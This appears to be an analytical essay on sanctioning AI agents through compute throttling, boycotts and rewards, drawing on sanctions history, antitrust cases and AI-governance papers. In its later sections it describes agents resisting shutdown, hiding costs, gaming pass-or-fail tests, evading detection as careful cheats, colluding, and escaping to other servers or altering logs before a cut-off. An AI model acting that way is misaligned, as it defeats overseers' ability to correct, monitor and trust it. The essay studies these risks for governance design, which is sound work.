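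Economic sanctions between states have a disputed record. The best-known count, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, rated about a third of cases as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 of their successes and accepted only five, crediting military force in many of the others. They disagree partly over what counts as success, since sanctions can impoverish a country without changing its policy, just as an operator can lose $10,000 and go on cheating. Third countries also undermine sanctions by trading with the target at a premium, like the tenth provider. But states, unlike a voluntary scheme, can compel their own companies to obey.

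BitTorrent, a system for sharing files, avoids second-order free-riding almost entirely. A user's program sends data mainly to the few users who are sending it data fastest, and reviews the choice every ten seconds or so, so users who share nothing receive little. The punisher loses nothing by withholding data, because doing so frees capacity for a more generous partner. Each program bases its choice on its own exchanges, so users don't need a verdict or a shared record. The program also reserves a slot for trying new partners, which lets newcomers get started but also gives users who share nothing a trickle of data.

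BitTorrent's incentives work because the victim is also the punisher. A cloud company is not the victim when the hypothetical agent defrauds a shop but pays its compute bills on time. BitTorrent's method would suit breaches against the provider, such as unpaid bills or attacks on its network. For other breaches, a scheme could try to give the provider a reason to act by making it liable for part of the harm that an agent does after the provider learns of the sanction.

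The McColo case is the closest of these to cutting off an agent. McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several large botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent much of the world's spam. In November 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after a *Washington Post* journalist shared evidence with them. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost immediately. A few days later, McColo briefly got back online through another network, which disconnected it after complaints. Spam returned to roughly its previous level within about four months.

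The boycott was fast because McColo depended on only two companies, and neither stood to gain much by keeping it as a customer, unlike the invented agent's ten providers. The boycott took away the spammers' means of sending spam for a while, but they remained free and their business was still profitable. The hijacked computers were still infected, and the spammers found other hosts. Throttling an agent's machines could have the same short-lived effect if the sanction did not also reach the operator. McColo's brief return shows that companies outside a boycott can weaken it, and the other network's response shows that complaints can sometimes persuade them to join.

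### Agents that no single company can stop

These boycotts all had an identifiable target and a limited number of suppliers. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) examines AI agents that run on networks designed to have neither. Its term "infrastructural hardness" means how strongly the systems beneath an agent resist being stopped or altered by any one party. An agent on an ordinary cloud service has low hardness, however clever it is, because the cloud company can switch it off.

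Hardness increases when many independent machines share the work, when the agent alone holds the keys to its money and accounts, and when it has enough resources to survive the loss of a supplier. It also rises when changing the network's rules takes widespread agreement, when nobody can alter the agent's code after launch, and when earlier choices make later changes difficult. These properties can differ between layers. At Spore.fun, a platform where agents issue their own tokens and create new agents, even the developers cannot shut an agent down after launch. Truth Terminal, an agent that attracted a $50,000 investment in Bitcoin, was much softer because it depended on a social media account that the social media company could suspend.

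Hardness describes what one party can do alone, so it does not rule out a collective sanction. Hu and Rong suggest that several parties acting together might succeed where each would fail alone, and that agents' dependence on token markets and compute suppliers could provide leverage. They offer these as research directions and do not work out a method.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot join the boycott by cutting off a sanctioned agent, because anyone can download and run the model. In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong write that people also alter and recombine published models within days of release. The boycott then depends on whoever supplies the chips.

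Suppliers are harder to organise in permissionless compute markets, where anyone can offer or rent chips and software matches the two sides. Suppose each supplier independently honours a sanction 99 per cent of the time. The chance that all of them refuse the customer is about 90 per cent with ten suppliers, but about one in 23,000 with 1,000. Several suppliers breaking the sanction would also compete for the customer, so none could charge the high price that partly punished the invented operator.

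The price on these markets therefore limits what a boycott by ordinary cloud companies can achieve. If the agent could run there for $1,200 a day, the boycott would cost its operator at most $200 a day, plus the expense of moving and any loss of speed or reliability. At $1,000 a day, the operator would face only the moving expense and any loss of speed or reliability. According to Hu and Rong, such a market can weaken governance without every agent using it, as long as the option exists and keeps getting cheaper.

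Some providers could not apply a sanction even if they wanted to, because their chips run programs in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot inspect. These providers don't know whose agent they are running, so they cannot use a list of sanctioned agents. They could accept only jobs that arrive with proof of good standing, but this requirement would work like a licence, and participants in a market built to admit anyone might well reject it. If enough participants voted for it, a rule in the market's own software could apply the requirement to every provider at once.

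Hu and Rong's *Sovereign Agents* treats an agent's economic dependence as a possible means of control, while their *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* warns that cutting an agent's funding does little once it earns enough to pay for its own computing. The two views are compatible if control is exercised through the agent's income. Withdrawing the owner's budget would not stop a self-supporting agent, but customers, exchanges and payment services could still refuse to deal with it. Against a hard agent, a boycott by those who pay it may therefore work better than one by those who supply its chips. Such a boycott would still have holdouts, such as an exchange willing to handle the agent's money for a higher fee.

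### When refusing together is illegal

Competition law may forbid a boycott even if every provider is willing to join it. In the United States, a company can generally choose its own customers, but the Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have ruled that some agreements among competitors not to deal with someone are illegal whatever the reason for them. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet certain conditions, including that consumers get a fair share of the benefits.

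In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*, a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1963, the exchange had ordered its member firms to cut their private telephone connections to a Texas securities dealer who was not a member. It gave him no reasons and no chance to reply. The exchange had a legal duty to police its members, but the Court held that this did not excuse a collective refusal to deal without fair procedures. Notice, evidence and a hearing may therefore help make a collective sanction such as throttling lawful as well as accurate.

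In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court declined to treat a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member without a hearing as automatically illegal. It reserved that treatment for cases such as those in which the group has market power or controls something businesses need to compete. A compute boycott works only if the agent cannot get compute elsewhere, so making the boycott more effective also makes it more like those that courts treat harshly.

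Shunning the tenth provider is even riskier, because nine competitors would be acting together against a tenth for selling to a customer they had all refused, and they might gain its business as a result. The communication that Sugaya and Wolitzky found essential would also involve competitors discussing whom to serve, which competition lawyers usually tell them to avoid.

The risk is smaller if an independent body publishes its findings and each provider decides for itself whether to act on them. A provider could state in its own contracts that it will suspend customers who lose a case. But unless the providers promise one another to follow every finding, any of them could keep selling to a sanctioned agent, and such a promise would again be an agreement among them. Legislation could remove the need for an agreement by requiring providers to refuse sanctioned agents, much as banks must refuse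 people on government sanctions lists. The scheme would then depend on the central authority that its designers had hoped to do without.

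## Whether the threat would change behaviour

If every provider obeyed, the scheme could reliably take the invented agent offline for 20 days. But the threat of this would prevent the fraud only if it reached somebody who understood it, would lose something they valued, and could make the agent behave differently.

Hu and Rong argue that ordinary regulation always works by addressing rules to someone, and they list four conditions for its success: an identifiable person or organisation to address, a way to detect breaches, an authority with jurisdiction, and a response. The response is the most demanding condition because the recipient must understand the rule and change course, and that change must alter what the system does. The agent, its operator, its developer and a state might each receive a threat of throttling.

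| Audience | What it must know | What it must value | What it must be able to change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The rule, and that a breach leads to a throttle | Future computing, or a goal that needs it | Its next action | It may have no stake in anything after the current task |
| Operator | What its agent is likely to do | Profit | Instructions, permissions, monitoring | It cannot foresee everything the agent does |
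| Developer | Which model misbehaved, and why | Sales and reputation | Training | It cannot recall a published model |
| State | What its rivals can see and would do | Survival and relative power | Whether a project goes ahead | Rivals may misjudge the project |

### An agent with nothing to lose

Employers can influence people by sharing profits with them or threatening to dismiss them. Kolt doubts that similar methods would work on AI agents, which by default value neither money nor freedom. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots maximise whatever their programmers tell them to maximise. A penalty influences such a system only if the system expects the penalty to reduce what it was told to maximise. For example, an agent told to increase a shop's sales has no reason to avoid a throttle unless it predicts that the throttle will reduce sales.

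Developers could try to build self-interest into agents, but Kolt thinks this might backfire. If an agent cared about its own money, its interests would conflict with those of the person it worked for. If the invented agent valued its compute budget, for example, it would have a reason to hide that it could do the same work for $600 a day. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown, which would weaken one of the main ways of stopping it. In controlled tests, some language models have already interfered with attempts to shut them down.

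Kolt also argues that many harms come from incompetence. A customer service agent asked an unfamiliar question may give wrong information about the company's policies. Threatening the agent cannot give it the knowledge it lacks, though threatening the operator might lead to better testing.

The reply in *httpi*, that an agent need not care about a fine, defends incapacitation and leaves Kolt's objection to deterrence unanswered.

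The threat of throttling could influence an agent that doesn't value compute for its own sake, because compute is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, similarly argues that developers could reward AIs even if they don't know what the AIs ultimately want, because resources and freedom would help with a wide variety of aims. Anyone who fears that an AI will go rogue to gain resources and freedom already assumes that the prospect of gaining them influences its behaviour.

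How well this works depends on how far ahead the agent's goal extends. Let V be the value it places on completing its current task, and W the value of everything that a throttle would later prevent. If cheating raises the chance of completing the task from 0.6 to 0.9, and a cheat has a 0.3 probability of being throttled, honesty is at least as good if

0.3 × W ≥ 0.3 × V

The agent must therefore value what it would lose later (W) at least as much as the task. This is plausible for an agent that manages a fund for years. But W is zero for an agent that starts afresh on each task and has no stake in the next one. W is also small if another copy can carry on the work, which may be why some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were willing to end their own runs.

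Distant goals also bring back one of Kolt's problems. An agent that needs compute next year has a reason to behave well to avoid being throttled, but it has the same reason to hide its conduct or resist shutdown.

### Operators and developers

The threat has a better chance with the operator, which loses the profit and can change the agent's instructions. If the operator does not intend the breach, the threat can still encourage it to take care. Suppose the invented agent has a 2 per cent chance each month of accidentally causing $3,000 of harm. With a 0.3 probability of a $10,000 penalty, the operator's expected loss is

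0.02 × 0.3 × $10,000 = $60 a month

The penalty would make it worth paying up to $30 a month for monitoring that halved the risk. That monitoring would also save potential victims $30 a month on average, so a penalty large enough to deter the fraud would encourage about the right amount of care.

However, $30 may not buy much monitoring. Kolt notes that agents are costly to monitor if they act at superhuman speed and scale, and that some of their work, such as making decisions for an online shop, is hard to evaluate. Having people check everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they could fail in the same ways.

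A threat is also less credible if carrying it out would harm many other people. Kolt points out that terminating an agent in a high-stakes setting may be impractical. An operator whose agent schedules a hospital's surgeries might expect the panel to back down.

A developer can change every copy of a model that it hosts, so a threat to the developer may prevent more harm than a threat to one operator. In the *httpi* example, in which Claude hacks a service, the case becomes public and some users leave Claude. Losing customers could hurt the developer more than the fine. If a verdict reduced a developer's $1 billion in annual sales by 0.1 per cent, the developer would lose $1 million, 100 times the penalty on the hypothetical operator.

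But a developer that wants to correct the fault may not know what to change. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) note in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that collusion between agents is difficult to trace to particular training episodes or network weights. They also warn that harsh penalties may make agents avoid legitimate cooperation, because detection systems struggle to distinguish it from collusion.

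Hu and Rong think threats fail altogether against some decentralised agents. It may be impossible to find anyone responsible, or, as with Tornado Cash, that person may no longer control the system. They call it a category error to govern such systems by addressing rules to people. They prefer limits built into the network, which are like a barrier in the middle of a road that works whether or not the driver knows the law.

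Their conclusion seems too strong, because punishment can also deter people from building a system in the first place. A prison sentence that fails to stop Tornado Cash may still discourage another programmer from launching something similar. The argument also barely applies to the invented operator, which can switch its agent off.

Hu and Rong give throttling some support, since the built-in limits they favour include caps on resource use. The Tornado Cash case also shows that outsiders can restrict a system without controlling it. According to research that Hu and Rong cite, sanctions left the service's code intact but sharply reduced transaction volume because intermediaries complied.

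### States that threaten each other's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a much larger threat to computing. It predicts that if one state tried to use superintelligent AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would fear that the state might control the AI and use it against them, or lose control and endanger everyone. If every state expected sabotage, none would have much reason to try. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

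The response could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as interfering with training or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants would come next, followed by physical attacks and then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not easily protect itself. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal insiders could still damage the project.

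This threat avoids the problem of the tenth provider because one capable rival can disable a project even if every other state does nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which are closer to collective throttling, but they do not explain how the switches would work.

For the threat to deter, each state must know that its rivals are able and willing to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance. They also suggest inspections, so that rivals can distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Their threat assumes rational leaders. For terrorists and other rogue actors, they rely on denying access to advanced chips, which is incapacitation rather than deterrence.

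Covert sabotage is not well suited to this plan. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so an attack can look like an ordinary fault and cause little diplomatic damage. But a state that mistakes the attack for a fault will repair it and continue. The attack delays the project, but the state learns nothing about its rivals' resolve.

A leading criticism of the proposal is that states cannot observe one another's progress clearly enough. A missile launch is hard to mistake, but AI systems improve gradually, and there is no agreed point at which an attack would be justified. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining such thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems that technical work alone cannot solve.

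Mistakes by rivals would weaken the threat of sabotage, just as wrongful convictions by a panel weaken the threat of its sanctions. If a state has an 80 per cent chance of being sabotaged when it races ahead and a 50 per cent chance when it holds back, restraint reduces its risk by only 30 percentage points. The state might then prefer to race and conceal the work.

### What survives the penalties

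Throttling can also change behaviour through selection, even if no agent understands the threat. Agents that lose their compute become rarer, and operators copy the agents that keep earning money. The *httpi* post hints at this when it describes alignment as reshaping the "fitness landscape" so that a selfish agent does best by being useful to society.

However, selection favours agents that avoid detection as well as those that behave. In a hypothetical population of 900 honest agents, 80 careless cheats and 20 careful ones, the scheme catches and permanently cuts off 60 per cent of the careless cheats each month but only 2 per cent of the careful ones. Because cheating is profitable, operators then copy the surviving cheats, increasing each group by 10 per cent. The number of honest agents stays the same.

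| | Start | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless cheats | 80 | Fewer than 1 | 0 |
| Careful cheats | 20 | 31 | 121 |
| Cheats the scheme catches in the next month | 48 | About 1 | About 2 |

After two years there are more cheats than at the start, but the scheme catches far fewer of them, so the number of detected breaches would make it look like a success. At this rate of copying, careful cheats become rarer only if the scheme catches more than about 9 per cent of them each month.

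Selection also requires operators to replace a throttled agent with a different one, rather than restart the same agent under a new name.

Pressure to improve a measured result can produce hidden misconduct. For example, *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) describes a simulated agent that repeatedly adjusted itself to save money. Over 579 interactions, it cut its costs by 98 per cent and passed every pass-or-fail test, even though the quality of its work was declining. Measures that tracked quality on a continuous scale detected the decline.

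They also simulated "threshold dancers", agents programmed to stay just under the threshold for being frozen. The group that included them had more harmful interactions than the baseline group but almost twice the total welfare. The two groups contained different mixes of agents, so the comparison does not show how much the threshold dancers themselves gained.

### Penalties in training, in prompts and in practice

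A penalty can be part of an agent's training, a warning in its prompt, or a loss of resources while it runs. Evidence about one of these may be weak evidence about the others.

Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Chica and others in which a penalty during training reduced collusion among agents that set prices for competing platforms in a simulated market. The agents used Q-learning, in which a program estimates the reward from each action and updates that estimate after every attempt. When left alone, they reliably learned to keep prices high without communicating. The researchers then added a penalty to the update whenever a platform's price exceeded market averages. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased and approached zero when the penalty was large.

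This shows that a learning agent can respond to a penalty, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers wrote the penalty into the calculation by which the agents learned, so the agents needed no separate reason to avoid it. A court cannot do this when it fines an agent that has already been trained. The penalty also followed automatically from the price, without an investigation or a hearing, so it could punish an honest seller whose prices were high because of high costs.

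Aiersilan and Savitt's main experiments come closer to taking away resources. Their simulator, SWARM, has agents interact over 20 rounds and estimates the probability that each interaction is harmful. The table gives the average probability of harm for accepted interactions and the total welfare the agents produced.

| Measure | Setting | Average probability of harm | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
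| Freeze agents whose harm score exceeds a limit | 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| | 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| | 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| | 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |
| Audit interactions at random | None | 0.299 | 112 |
| | Half | 0.300 | 107 |
| Tax transactions | 0% | 0.294 | 136 |
| | 30% | 0.313 | 72 |
| Charge agents for the expected harm | None | 0.315 | 262 |
| | All | 0.315 | −68 |

In Aiersilan and Savitt's experiment, audits made almost no difference to harm. The likely explanation is that most of the agents followed fixed scripts. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that these agents could not change their strategy in response to a penalty, so the experiment could not have detected deterrence. They also suggest that the penalties may have been too weak, or that low audit rates may already deter as much as higher ones would. The second suggestion can't explain the result, because harm was the same with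 no audits.

The experiment could detect incapacitation, because freezing an agent temporarily removes it, however it is scripted to behave. Lowering the limit from 0.50 to 0.35 reduced harm by a tenth and welfare by a quarter. Lowering it to 0.20 made both results worse. An honest agent's interactions had an estimated 0.26 probability of harm, which is above the 0.20 limit, so that limit probably froze honest agents too.

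Aiersilan and Savitt also define a deposit that agents lose after a violation, but they report no results for it. They found that strict governance reduced welfare by 40 per cent without reducing harm. That comparison used different agents and payoffs as well as different rules, so it does not isolate the effect of the rules.

In a companion simulation, charging agents for harm and adjusting the standard for accepting interactions together reduced harm by 34 per cent. Some of this reduction may have come from rejecting bad interactions rather than from agents behaving better. When Aiersilan and Savitt introduced agents that could learn from rejection, welfare recovered substantially.

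A rule in a prompt may affect language-model agents much less than outside enforcement does. Aiersilan and Savitt cite work by Pierucci and others in which fixed enforcement reduced collusion substantially compared with written policies alone. In their own tests of related questions, they gave Claude models prompts that encouraged bad behaviour in 54 episodes and found no statistically reliable change in conduct. In another test, GPT-4o Mini rejected about 73 of 80 possible deals in a market that contained deceptive traders. This suggests a language model can be cautious about a bad deal, but it does not show how the model would respond to a threatened throttle. The samples were small, and the models date from 2024.

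Unexpectedly, agents told to put safety first scored slightly worse on harm, because the scoring system misclassified their cautious language as a lack of cooperation. Throttles based on an automatic score like this one could therefore punish the most careful agents.

A better experiment would separate deterrence from incapacitation. Researchers could give language-model agents a compute budget that carries over between tasks, and tell a random half of them that breaking a rule will reduce it. If the warned agents broke fewer rules than the others before the first throttle, the warning would have deterred them. The researchers could then throttle a random half of the unwarned agents that broke the rules. Comparing the two halves while the throttles lasted would show how much harm the loss of compute prevented. The agents would have to believe the warning, and models that have learned to recognise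 tests may not.

### Rewards for good behaviour

Carlsmith suggests making good behaviour more attractive. In his account, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one. The same comparison applies to an agent that is considering a fraud. Let A be the value the agent expects from behaving, B what it gets if misconduct succeeds, C what it gets if misconduct fails, and s the probability of success. The agent behaves if

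A ≥ sB + (1 − s)C

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting away with misconduct (s = 0.9), and that misconduct is worth 100 to it if it gets away with it (B) and zero if it is caught (C). The expected value of misconduct is then 90, so an agent that expects only 80 from behaving will misbehave. A threat would have to reduce C by 100 to close the gap, because the agent expects to suffer the penalty only one time in ten. A reward of 10 for behaving would have the same effect. Rewards may therefore work where threats do not, particularly when detection is poor.

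But an undetected cheat would usually collect the reward too. A reward of 10 would then shift the balance by only 1, the same as a penalty of 10 would. A reward works better than a penalty only if undetected cheats cannot claim it. Carlsmith's solutions include rewarding cooperation that people can verify, such as a report of misconduct backed by evidence, and offering something that successful misconduct would destroy. Legal protection, for instance, is worth little to an AI that has overthrown the legal order.

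Idowu and colleagues propose a similar reward for agents that collude. The first agent to report the others would escape punishment, and later reporters would be rewarded less. The method comes from competition law. In the European truck cartel case of 2016, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. An AI agent that reported others could keep its compute, but this would motivate it only if it had some use for the compute.

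Rewards have difficulties too. The agent must believe the offer, and Carlsmith notes that people have already made false offers to AIs. An agent with unlimited ambitions may also require too large a reward. And rewards must go to everyone who earns them, whereas a threat that deters everyone never has to be carried out. If 1,000 operators each received $1,500 a year for good conduct, the scheme would cost $1.5 million a year.

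Carlsmith objects to threatening AIs, though he does not claim that threats fail to deter. He objects partly because the AIs' interests may matter morally. He also fears a future in which powerful agents routinely threaten one another and sometimes carry out the threats, which could be disastrous for everyone. He defines a threat as something people do mainly because the AI does not want it. Under this definition, cutting off an agent to stop a fraud would not count as a threat, but keeping it offline after its operator has fixed the fault might.

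He is more comfortable with withholding a benefit. If a plumber tries to steal from a customer, he says, the customer can stop paying the plumber without trying to hurt him. A scheme could likewise give agents with good records extra compute and withdraw only the extra after a breach. The agent would then still have something to lose, which matters if it might otherwise try to act before the sanction begins.

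### Acting before the cut-off

A threatened cut-off can provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Carlsmith observes that agents often have the strongest reasons for destructive action when their cooperative options are worst. Suppose an agent values its continued operation at 100. Escaping to another company's servers would be worth 300, but an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success and failure would leave the agent with nothing. An attempt is therefore worth 60 on average, so the agent stays. If it then learns that a permanent cut-off begins tomorrow, staying becomes worth almost nothing, and trying to escape becomes the better choice.

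The threat of throttling might prompt an agent to escape, but only if the agent has goals beyond its current task, and this is also the kind of agent the threat might deter. Such an agent might also copy its files, spend its remaining budget or alter its logs. A credible promise of reinstatement would reduce the danger. If a 20-day pause lowered the value of staying only from 100 to 90, an agent that valued escape at less than 90 would still have no reason to leave.

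A fair hearing requires notice, which creates a similar problem. It would be safer to suspend the agent's most dangerous permissions before sending the notice. The panel could also notify only the operator, but an agent that reads its operator's email would still find out.
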